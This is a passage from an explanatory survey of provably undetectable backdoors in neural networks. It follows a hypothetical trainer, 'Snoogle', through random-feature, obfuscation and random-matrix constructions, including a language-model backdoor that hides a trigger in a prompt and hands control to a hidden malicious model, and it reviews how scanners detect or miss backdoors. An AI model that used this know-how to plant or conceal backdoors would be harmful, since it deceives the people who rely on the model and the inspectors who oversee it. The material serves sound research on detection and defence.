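The model also contains no routine that an inspector could find and delete, the way the bank could delete Snoogle's signature check. Collins and colleagues stress that a faithful implementation has no step that looks for a trigger. It computes the same formula for every input, and the answer flips only because of how the key lines up with the first layer.

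Cryptographers have dealt with sabotaged randomness before. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson described a possible backdoor in Dual EC, a random number generator in a standard published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the Dual EC case and Young and Yung's 1990s work on using cryptography to subvert cryptographic systems as forerunners of their own idea.

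### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors, a popular family that includes one Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies more than it should, because poisoned training examples tend to produce one. Snoogle's network has no poisoned examples. Its weights do have an unusual direction, but the variance along it is normal. The sheets are so close together relative to the width of the cloud that a key of length 20 changes the variance by less than a computer's rounding error.

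A better spectral method would not help, because any efficient method that detected the backdoor would also distinguish pancakes from honest normal vectors, and so solve the lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't depend on lattices, from 2017 and 2019 papers proving that algorithms limited to taking averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems.

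The weights still contain a trace of the backdoor. A polynomial number of samples holds enough information to reveal the sheets. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every direction, so the guarantee is only that this search would take too long.

### The ReLU version

Cosine units are unusual in modern networks, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. An honest trainer draws m lists gᵢ of standard normal numbers. For an input x, the network averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over the lists and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold τ fitted to the data.

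Snoogle instead draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution whose variance is slightly higher along one secret direction ν (1 + θ) than in any perpendicular direction (1). ν is a unit vector with only k non-zero entries, where k is smaller than √d. To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds λν to the input for some number λ.

For an input of length 1 without the trigger, each ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ has variance close to 1, and the average ReLU output is about 1/√(2π), or 0.4. The trigger raises the variance to about 1 + λ²(1 + θ), and the average output rises with the square root of the variance until it passes the threshold. The backdoor can only turn a no into a yes, but that is enough for Snoogle's refused applicants.

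Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA looks for one that involves only a few coordinates. The assumption that this is hard rests on the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on n points, a coin flip decides whether each pair is joined. Someone may then secretly join every pair within a group of k points. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened if k is much smaller than √n. The ReLU construction therefore relies on planted clique being hard in typical cases, while the cosine construction relies on lattice problems being hard in the worst case.

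Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the ReLU construction, and its key seems to give little advantage. Adding any long vector to the input raises the variance, whether or not the vector points along ν. With θ = 1/2 and a threshold of 1, the key-holder needs to add a vector of length about 1.9, while an outsider needs a length of about 2.3 in almost any other direction.

### Limits of the random-feature constructions

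Both constructions have a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. In most networks, gradient descent adjusts every layer. This could easily ruin a cosine backdoor, because the key works only while each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ stays near a half-integer. With a key of length 20, independent random changes of about 0.01 to each weight would shift these products by about 0.2. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors built from signature checks survive further training, but they have no such proof for either of these constructions. They left open the problem of planting a backdoor in the starting weights that persists through gradient descent.

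The key also leaks easily, because subtracting an application from its cleaned version reveals it. The bank could use the result as evidence by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every unit in the network and looking at the fractional parts. About one in fifty would fall within 0.01 of a half in an honest network, while nearly all of them could in Snoogle's. No efficient inspector can find the backdoor before a trigger leaks, but a single leak lets anybody check for it in seconds. On the cosine network, outsiders can outdo the key-holder in any case, which Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

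### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. One obvious idea is to start with the signature backdoor, which is non-replicable, and scramble the network so that nobody can recognise the verification routine.

Cryptographers' strongest tool for hiding a backdoor from someone who reads every weight is indistinguishability obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues defined in 2001. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs written as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator takes a circuit and returns another that gives the same output on every input, with at most a polynomial increase in size and running time. If two circuits have the same size and behave identically on all inputs, the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient test can tell their obfuscated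 versions apart. For twenty years it was unclear whether such an obfuscator could exist, until Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) built one from well-founded cryptographic assumptions.

The guarantee doesn't directly help Snoogle, because a backdoored classifier and a clean one behave differently on triggered inputs. It also doesn't cover comparisons between an obfuscated network and one produced by ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that the guarantee is too weak to give white-box undetectability.

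In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) dealt with the second difficulty by changing what counts as honest training. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a company trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The final network behaves almost exactly like the original, with small differences due to rounding. They argue that a company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. Snoogle does the same but plants a backdoor in the circuit just before obfuscating it.

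The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Snoogle picks a secret seed s* and stores the generator's output for s* in the circuit. The circuit reads part of each input's least significant bits as a candidate seed, runs the generator on it, and compares the result with the stored string. If they match, the hidden behaviour can switch on.

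We can show that an inspector can't detect this by using a third circuit that has the same check but stores a truly random string. With 128-bit seeds there are 2¹²⁸ possible outputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the chance that any seed matches the random string is at most one in 2¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input passes the third circuit's check. In that case it behaves exactly like the clean circuit, and the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable if they are the same size. The third circuit differs from Snoogle's only in its stored string, so an inspector who could tell them apart could also tell pseudorandom strings from random ones. If the inspector can't distinguish the clean circuit from the third, or the third from Snoogle's, the inspector can't distinguish the clean one from Snoogle's.

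Kalavasis and colleagues explain why they didn't use a simpler check, such as a logical formula that only Snoogle knows how to satisfy. No known efficient algorithm can solve all such formulas, but Snoogle has to plant one particular formula, and a detector that happened to have the right answer built in would succeed. Undetectability needs a problem that is hard for randomly chosen instances. A pseudorandom generator provides one, because its output is hard to tell from random when the seed is chosen at random.

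The seed alone would give a replicable backdoor, since every triggered input would contain s*. The circuit therefore also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input. With both checks, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every honest obfuscated pipeline has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. This is how it compares with the 2022 constructions:

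| Construction | Honest training it imitates | Strongest tester it escapes | Assumption | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | any | black-box | one-way functions | yes |
| Cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random Fourier Features | white-box | lattice problems | no |
| ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | threshold on random ReLU features | white-box | planted clique | no |
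| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | any, followed by obfuscation | white-box | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | yes |

Backdooring a language model also requires a way to hide the seed and signature in text, which lacks the least significant bits that can carry them in a picture or a loan application. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that Snoogle has a steganographic function, which hides one message inside another, and can use it to write the seed and signature into an ordinary-looking prompt. When the checks pass, the backdoored model sends the prompt to a second, malicious language model inside the same circuit. The hidden behaviour could then be anything a language model can do, whereas in the classifier it is only a fixed answer.

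### What the obfuscation result is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this result must themselves contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than ordinary networks. This is a serious restriction, because the theorem covers only an inspector choosing between two obfuscated networks, and nobody publishes models in that form. A bank that received one could refuse it and ask for an ordinary network, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that Snoogle's backdoor stays hidden. The suggested reason for obfuscating, to protect trade secrets, is also weaker than it looks, because a company can keep the weights private and let customers send queries. The plain signature backdoor is already undetectable in that setting.

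The NeurIPS abstract of *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, describes a general strategy for neural networks and doesn't mention this condition. The longer paper on the same work, which has "obfuscated" in its title, states the pipeline as an assumption.

The other objection is inefficiency. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that indistinguishability obfuscation probably exists, but describe the constructions as "concretely inefficient" and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". They suggest trying heuristic obfuscation methods, which are faster but have no security proof, and leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough.

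## Can a backdoor leave no trace in the weights at all?

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the cosine backdoor by trying every direction until the parallel sheets appeared. For one class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that even this inspector could almost never confirm. They posted their paper on a cryptography archive in July 2026 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

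Their guarantee uses total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions with densities p and q, it is

½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

For dice, the integral becomes a sum over the six faces. The loaded die in the first section shows a six 3.3 percentage points more often than a fair die, and every other face 0.67 points less often. The differences add up to 6.7 points, and half of that is 3.3. This is the advantage of a tester who rolls once and answers "loaded" on a six, and no other one-roll test can do better, even with unlimited computing power. In general, the total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have on a single sample. If backdoored models are within 1% of honest ones by this measure, nobody who receives one model can have an advantage of more than 1%.

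### Inputs that collide

The key to this backdoor does not flip an answer. It lets its holder produce invariance-based adversarial examples, which differ greatly from the original input but get almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs x and x′ a δ-colliding pair for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The smaller δ is, the stronger the collision.

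Collisions matter most for embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get nearby lists. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* gives the example of Apple's NeuralHash, a 2021 system that computes a code for each photo on a phone and compares it with the codes in a database. Someone who could give an innocent photo a code that matches one in the database could frame the photo's owner. Bogdanov and colleagues warn more generally of false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems.

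### Three constraints on the network

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- **The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses the input.** It multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them. Bogdanov and colleagues justify this as a form of random-feature learning. By a 1984 lemma of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, such a matrix roughly preserves the distances between data points while shortening the data, which saves parameters. They chose the normal distribution mainly to simplify the analysis and suspect that other distributions would work.
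- **The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz.** If two inputs to these layers are a distance r apart, the outputs are between αr and βr apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β. The ratio β/α is called the distortion. Other researchers have deliberately limited how much a network can stretch distances, because this makes it more robust to small changes.
- **The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range.** Computers store all data to finite precision, text is discrete anyway, and common image formats use pixel values from 0 to 255.

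The proof also depends on the last two conditions. If a later layer mapped different inputs to the same output, an outsider might find those collisions without the key. Vaikuntanathan also points out that if inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could use linear algebra to find a change to the input that a compressing matrix sends exactly to zero. Restricting inputs to whole numbers blocks that method.

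The second condition rules out ordinary ReLU units, so the network has to use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of zeroing them. It also prevents any layer after the first from compressing, which rules out a final layer with ten outputs, one per class, and the bank's approve-or-refuse classifier. But there is no fixed limit on depth, as Vafa (2026) emphasised in *Backdoors in ML*, whereas the white-box constructions of 2022 had a single hidden layer.

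### Drawing the layer to fit the key

Snoogle, now supplying an embedding model, starts by choosing the key z, a list of n random signs (+1 or −1). It then draws the rows of the first layer so that, for each row a, the product ⟨a, z⟩ is at most κ√n in size, where κ is a tiny number. In an honest matrix, this product is typically about √n in size.

Redrawing rows until they fit would take too long. Instead, Snoogle picks a tiny target for each row's dot product with the key z and draws an honest row conditioned on hitting it. In effect, it draws an honest row and shifts it slightly along z. Suppose n = 4, the target is zero, the key is (1, −1, −1, 1), and the honest row is (0.8, −0.3, 1.1, 0.5). The row's dot product with the key is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5/4 = 0.125 times the key gives (0.675, −0.175, 1.225, 0.375), whose dot product with the key is zero. Each entry shifts much less in longer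 rows. With n = 10,000, the shift is about 0.01, while the entries themselves are typically about 1 in size.

Snoogle then trains the rest of the network exactly as the client asked. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, it submits x + z. The first layer computes A(x + z) = Ax + Az, where Az is almost zero, and the later layers can magnify that small difference by a factor of at most β.

This doesn't contradict the lemma that random matrices roughly preserve distances. The lemma covers inputs chosen independently of the matrix, and Snoogle chose the matrix to fit z.

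### Why the layer looks honest

Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not identify a backdoor just by finding a list of signs that the matrix shrinks almost to nothing, because honest matrices have such lists too. There are 2ⁿ lists of signs, and an honest matrix shrinks any particular one this much with probability about (0.8κ)^m. If κ is twice 2^(−n/m), an honest matrix has about 1.6^m such lists on average, or roughly 10²⁰ when m = 100.

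If N(A) is the number of lists that could be the key to a matrix A, Snoogle's method produces A with a probability proportional to N(A) times its honest probability, because any of those lists could have led to it. Matrices with more possible keys therefore turn up slightly too often. If half of all honest matrices had 99 possible keys and the other half had 101, Snoogle's method would produce the second kind 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, so the best possible inspector would have an advantage of half a percentage point.

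The proof therefore has to show that N(A) is nearly the same for almost all honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues do this by comparing the average of N² with the square of the average of N, which are equal only if N never varies. The ratio of these two quantities is close to 1 when m is large and n is much larger than m.

Similar constructions in cryptography use modular arithmetic or other algebraic structures, whose symmetry keeps the number of solutions constant or nearly so. Neural networks compute with real numbers, where nearby inputs have nearby outputs, so whether the matrix shrinks one list is correlated with whether it shrinks another. Most of the variation in N comes from pairs of lists that are almost at right angles. Each such pair has only a tiny correlation, but there are so many of these pairs that together they contribute more than the most similar lists do.

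Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the resulting bound on the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is √(m/n), or about 1% when n/m is 10,000. Less compression gives a weaker guarantee. Vaikuntanathan mentions vision models that turn a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 768 numbers. If a single random layer did all the compression, n/m would be 196 and the bound would be about 7%.

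### The trace that remains

The bound can't be improved by much, because a simple test nearly reaches it. An inspector squares every weight in the first layer and adds the results. For an honest matrix, the total averages mn. Snoogle's corrections remove almost everything in the direction of z from each of the m rows, which lowers the average by about m. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(2mn). When n/m is 10,000, the drop is 0.7% of a standard deviation. An inspector who answers "backdoored" whenever the total is below mn − m/2 has an advantage of about 0.3%.

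This advantage shrinks toward zero as n/m grows, but only in proportion to √(m/n), which is too slow to be cryptographically negligible. The 2022 cosine backdoor has a stronger guarantee against efficient inspectors, because its lattice assumption limits them to a negligible advantage. The new backdoor's guarantee permits a slightly larger advantage but also covers inspectors with unlimited computing power.

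The trace could matter to someone who collected many models, but it gives a client with one model almost no evidence of a backdoor. If Snoogle used a fresh key each time and n/m were 10,000, an inspector would need about 20,000 of its models before the combined totals differed from honest ones by one standard deviation.

### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of a backdoor by its strength, which they define as

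bs(M; z) = (smallest ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that any efficient outsider can reach) / (largest ‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ over all inputs x).

The outsider has the full model and may pick any pair of different inputs, while the key-holder has to succeed on every input. The definition must consider only efficient outsiders, because one with unlimited time could find z by trying every list of signs, and then no backdoor would have a strength above 1.

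They prove that the strength is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion),

up to smaller factors. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹ and √(nm) is about 30,000. Extra layers add to the distortion. Each leaky ReLU layer with a slope of 0.01 can multiply it by 100, so ten of them could cost a factor of 10²⁰, which still leaves an enormous number. In practice, rounding would limit the strength long before this. The proof assumes that the numbers are stored with enough precision, but a weight in the common 32-bit format has only about seven significant digits, so a delivered model could not cancel the key's effect nearly that exactly.

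The lower bound depends on how close a collision an outsider can find. Because the later layers cannot squeeze different inputs together, any close collision in the whole network gives a whole-number vector that the first layer shrinks almost to zero. Finding such a vector for a random matrix is at least as hard as solving standard lattice problems in the worst case. When n/m is 100, a typical matrix shrinks some vectors by a factor of about 10³⁰, but the best known efficient method finds only vectors that it shrinks by a factor of about 10. Vaikuntanathan conjectures that no efficient method can do much better. He says that lattice assumptions are not enough to prove this, so Bogdanov and colleagues use a weaker bound that does follow from them.

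The 2022 cosine backdoor, as Christ and Gunn pointed out, has a strength below 1. Vaikuntanathan, who helped design that backdoor, now requires that the attack be hard without the key, and lists as an open problem whether classification models can have white-box undetectable backdoors at all. (The obfuscation result of 2024 covers only models whose honest trainers also obfuscate them.)

Vaikuntanathan's lecture notes with colleagues now present the cosine construction as a source of collisions instead. If the products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ with a key s are close to whole numbers, adding s to an input leaves every cosine almost unchanged. The notes show that the key-holder can do this, but they don't prove that an outsider can't. When a classifier has only two possible answers, it means little that two inputs share one, since any two approved loan applications do.

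### Experiments

To show that a network under these constraints can learn something, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The model's first layer was a frozen 256 × 784 matrix, and they added a training penalty to keep the later layers close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings was about 89% accurate on test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In one example, they added a scaled-up copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot, and the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

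They scaled up the key because changing every pixel by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, is invisible and should not affect a good image model's output anyway. They also had to make the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

Neither guarantee is meaningful for a network of this size. Since n/m is about 3, the bound on the total variation distance is roughly 57% before constants and logarithms, and the formula for strength gives less than 1. Bogdanov and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave the actual distance for future work.

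Another experiment tested how well an outsider could do against a single backdoored layer. For matrices with n = 100, it compared the size of Az for the planted key with the best result from three other methods. The simplest picked the shortest column of the matrix. The other two, Cool and KernelRound, came from an earlier paper and had 100 tries each.

| Rows (m) | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
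|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key beat the best rival by a factor of between 190 million and 390 million. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly a billion. They also tried LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on matrices with n up to 50 and m = 0.3n. LLL always finds the key if κ is small enough, but it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for m = 15. For larger n, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail at any κ. A standard statistical test showed no sign that the rows of a backdoored matrix deviated from a normal distribution.

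But the theorem does not cover the keys in the table. When n/m is 10, an honest matrix typically shrinks some list of signs by a factor of about a thousand, not billions. An inspector with unlimited computing power who found one of these keys would know that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails when κ is this small. They think it quite plausible that no efficient test could find the difference, but have not proved it. An attacker therefore has to choose between a key covered by the theorem, of a kind that honest matrices also contain, and a stronger key that might be hidden, but only from efficient inspectors.

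### What only the key-holder knows

Where the theorem applies, honest and backdoored models contain the same kind of colliding inputs, and nothing in the matrix identifies the list of signs Snoogle started from.

If the total variation distance is 1%, we can pair honest runs with dishonest ones so that both produce exactly the same file 99 times out of 100. In the honest run, nobody knows a collision and no efficient search will reveal one, while in the dishonest run Snoogle has a collision for every input. The claim "nobody planted this" therefore describes how someone made the file and what that person knows, rather than the file itself. Two AI systems debating the claim before a judge could not settle it by quoting weights.

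*Undetectable* here refers only to the model itself. The random seed, Snoogle's records or a leaked key could still reveal the backdoor. A leaked key would be strong evidence, because under the lattice assumption no one could feasibly have computed it from the finished model.

Snoogle could also prove that it has the key. A verifier would run the model on two inputs, the all-zero input and z, and check that the outputs are nearly equal. No similar test can show that Snoogle doesn't have a key. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using the test to establish who trained a model, but strictly it shows only who drew the first layer, since the key would still work if someone else retrained the later layers within the constraints. Anyone who sees z can use the backdoor, so they propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let Snoogle show that it has a valid key without revealing it.

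The key also gives Snoogle only limited power in this construction. Snoogle can add a fixed pattern of signs, or a multiple of it, to any input with almost no effect on the output, but it can't choose what the altered input looks like or make the model give an output of its choice. Vaikuntanathan's talk describes the collisions as unrelated images with very close embeddings, but the theorem provides the original image plus that pattern. Framing someone in the NeuralHash example would take more control. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant stronger kinds of control with the same guarantee.

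Some designers of defences now regard inspecting the weights as futile. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites both the computational and the statistical results as reasons to abandon detection. Instead, it builds into the model a chosen property defined relative to a publicly declared monitor, and certifies that the model has it.

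## Do the proofs reach networks in use, and what does a passed scan show?

The white-box proofs described so far cover networks that few people deploy. Classifiers downloaded from public repositories are not obfuscated, and usually all their layers have been trained. In 2026, three groups tried to bring the constructions closer to practice, but only one proved a theorem about trained networks.

### Sparse secrets in a pre-trained classifier

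Choudhary and colleagues start from an already trained image classifier. Its encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a few fully connected layers turn that list into a score for each class. Snoogle leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a faint pattern to some weights in the later layers, along secret directions that involve only a few coordinates, then hides the pattern with random noise. The trigger is a slight change to the picture that pushes the encoder's output along the first secret direction. The altered layers then carry that signal through to the score for the class Snoogle chose.

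An inspector who looks for the pattern under the noise faces sparse PCA, the same problem that hides the ReLU backdoor of 2022. The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference copy that has the noise but not the pattern. Under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient inspector, even with all the weights, can tell the two apart with an advantage that stays above a positive constant as the layers grow wider. This guarantee is weaker than one of negligible advantage, and the theorem doesn't give the rate at which the advantage shrinks.

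The proof also relies on the noise, because nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues instead create a known distribution around the original model and argue that every copy drawn from it is clean, since small noise doesn't change a classifier's top answer when that answer leads by a clear margin. Their lemma covers only inputs with such a margin, yet they describe the copy as computing the same function on every input. In their experiments, the original and the noisy copy agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of samples, depending on the network and dataset.

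*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, raises a more serious objection, that ordinary training would not produce the noisy copy. The theorem gives no reason to think that the noise itself is hard to spot. Choudhary and colleagues answer that a sound detector must never reject a clean model, and the noisy copy is clean, so noise can't be grounds for rejection. That argument holds for sound detectors, but a repository could refuse models with unexplained noise in their weights, much as a bank could refuse an obfuscated network, and honest publishers would lose very little. Eggen and colleagues add that the proof assumes ReLU units, while many newer networks use smoother ones.

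The experiments used a small convolutional network, a larger one called ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to patches of an image. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made the networks assign between 93.5% and 99.6% of pictures to the chosen class. On a set of traffic signs, the average was between 60.8% and 75%, and results varied widely from run to run.

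Choudhary and colleagues then ran three scanners on 90 backdoored models and 90 noisy references. Besides Neural Cleanse, they used FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in the network's internal representations, and UNICORN, which looks in both places. Adding up their results over all nine settings gives these counts:

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean references flagged (of 90) |
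|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

The paper reports a mean advantage of 0.12 and calls it close to random guessing. The counts are more informative than this mean, which averages the absolute value of each gap. With ten models per setting, even a coin-flipping detector would score above zero on this measure. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here. UNICORN probably did a little better than chance, but it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoors.

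Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test. The noisy reference stays within 0.2 points of the original, but the backdoored ResNet-18 fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on house-number digits and from 86.8% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10. A client who knew what this design normally achieves would notice, so in those settings the backdoored models are not hidden in the formal sense. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns layers that grow without limit, but its guarantee evidently did not yet hold at these sizes. The Vision Transformer lost at most 1.4 points and is the more convincing case.

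After 20 passes of further training on a few hundred clean pictures, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, but on ResNet-18 with house numbers its success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

### A direction that the network learned by itself

A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent the difference as a direction somewhere in its internal activations. Eggen and colleagues find such a direction instead of hiding a random one. They strengthen it in the weights of one layer near the output, then compute a faint change to the picture that pushes the activations in that direction.

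Snoogle has no proof of undetectability. The 2022 proof needs a random key and weights from a known distribution. Snoogle's key comes from what the network learned, so an inspector can estimate it, and the distribution of the weights is unknown. Its undetectability rests on a conjecture that an inspector with no clean copy could not tell whether a strong direction came from Snoogle or from ordinary training. The conjecture is plausible because networks without backdoors also have many strong learned directions. But refuting it might take only a clever statistic, whereas refuting the 2022 result would take an efficient algorithm for a famous hard problem.

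The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, with ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images. On average, the trigger worked on 93% of pictures in the backdoored networks and 53% in the unmodified ones, where it reached 96% in one case. More than half of its effect is therefore that of an ordinary adversarial example, which anyone can use without changing the weights. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors. Accuracy fell by nine points in the worst case and by three points or less for every Vision Transformer.

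Eggen and colleagues also conclude that no defence they tried neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model, but their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. In two ResNet18 cases, capping the largest weights reduced the trigger's success rate to 54% and 35%, compared with 49% and 27% on the clean network. This removed most of the increase Snoogle had produced, while they limited the loss of accuracy to 5%.

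### The cosine backdoor in ordinary code

Collins and colleagues built the 2022 cosine backdoor with two standard scientific Python libraries, so it doesn't require specialist cryptographic tools. In their main test, each input had 64 numbers, the network had 1,200 cosine units, and the key had ten non-zero entries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

At first the key flipped only 86.9% of answers, because their program used a loose tolerance for how close the products had to be to half-integers. Tightening it raised the rate to at least 99.8%. A random vector used in place of the key flipped about 49%, so someone without the key would almost certainly flip any given answer by trying ten random vectors, the weakness Christ and Gunn pointed out.

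Six statistical checks found no difference between the backdoored and clean models. Some looked at the weights, for instance at whether they followed a bell curve or varied too much in some direction, and others compared the outputs. A smaller set of checks over ten settings, with up to 128 input numbers and 40 key entries, also found no difference. To rule out that the checks were too weak, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the checks don't raise false alarms, but testing whether they can detect a difference would require a pair of models known to differ.

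None of the six is a lattice attack either, though that is the obvious way to attack this key. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that the results are no evidence of cryptographic hardness. They observed that the backdoor is easy to build and works. The claim that nobody can find it still rests on the 2022 proof, which gives no assurance for keys this small.

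### Cryptography in a network of real numbers

The signature backdoor has a different practical problem. Signature schemes work on bits, while a neural network accepts any number, including 0.3 or −7. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026) showed that the natural way to write a cipher as a ReLU network gives correct results on bits but leaks the secret when given other numbers.

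Shamir's slides on *Deep Neural Cryptography* illustrate the leak with a three-bit lock. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the other seven combinations. Someone who can submit only bits may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations to find an n-bit secret. Someone who can submit any number can set every input to 0.5 and then add n to one input at a time. Here, (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first secret bit is 1, and (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second is 0. This method finds a 128-bit secret in 128 queries. Using related tricks, Gerault and colleagues recovered the key of AES, the standard cipher, in every trial.

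A signature check puts no secret in the network that could leak, but an outsider might find a string of fractions that the network accepts as a signature. The unforgeability proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strings of bits. Shamir notes that Goldwasser and colleagues considered only inputs of zeros and ones, which he calls technically correct. Their threshold units can turn any number into a bit, but ReLU units can't, because a ReLU network's output never jumps.

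Gerault and colleagues fix this with a filter made of ReLU units. One part uses a steep ramp to turn each input into 0 or 1 unless it lies in the middle third between 0 and 1, and a second part forces the output to zero if any input lies there. They prove that an attacker who could fool the protected check with fractional inputs could also forge an ordinary signature. The filter adds a fixed number of layers and relatively few units, so Snoogle could include it with almost no extra computation.

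The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the filter fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the first-round key of the protected AES network in 128 chosen queries. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, so more precision doesn't help. They block the attack by limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step, but it is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. A backdoor proved unforgeable may therefore be forgeable once Snoogle builds it into a network.

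### How well scanners find ordinary backdoors

Most attackers plant backdoors without cryptography, by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. Scanners can often find these backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of the stronger results for language models, Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which exploits models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner draws text from the model, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them by how strangely the model responds to each. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

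The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, where the output varies from case to case, it rebuilt a working trigger for most of six models. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, though, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

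The method depends on the trigger being a piece of text that the model will output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that premise on a backdoor tied to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a type of task set off the attack instead of a trigger phrase. A publicly released trigger scanner gave 18 such models a median score of 0.14, against 0.17 for clean models. It gave 0.86 to a model with an explicit trigger phrase, but it detected only two of the four control models that had one.

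Other scanners examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a false-alarm rate can fail to hold when training conditions change. The published rate for one weight statistic came entirely from models trained with the same recipe. When the researchers trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the statistic flagged two of them. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the statistic still caught every backdoored model in that run. The margins were narrower on two other families of language model, and for one of those the threshold was based on a single clean model.

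False alarms can also be common in a scanner that catches nearly everything. *TokenScanner* (2026) covers small add-on files that adapt image generators. The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary, and it caught 96.55% of backdoored files while flagging 10.95% of clean ones. (Probes that read a language model's internal activations have also done very well on models trained to misbehave on cue, but in controlled settings.)

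### The official assessment

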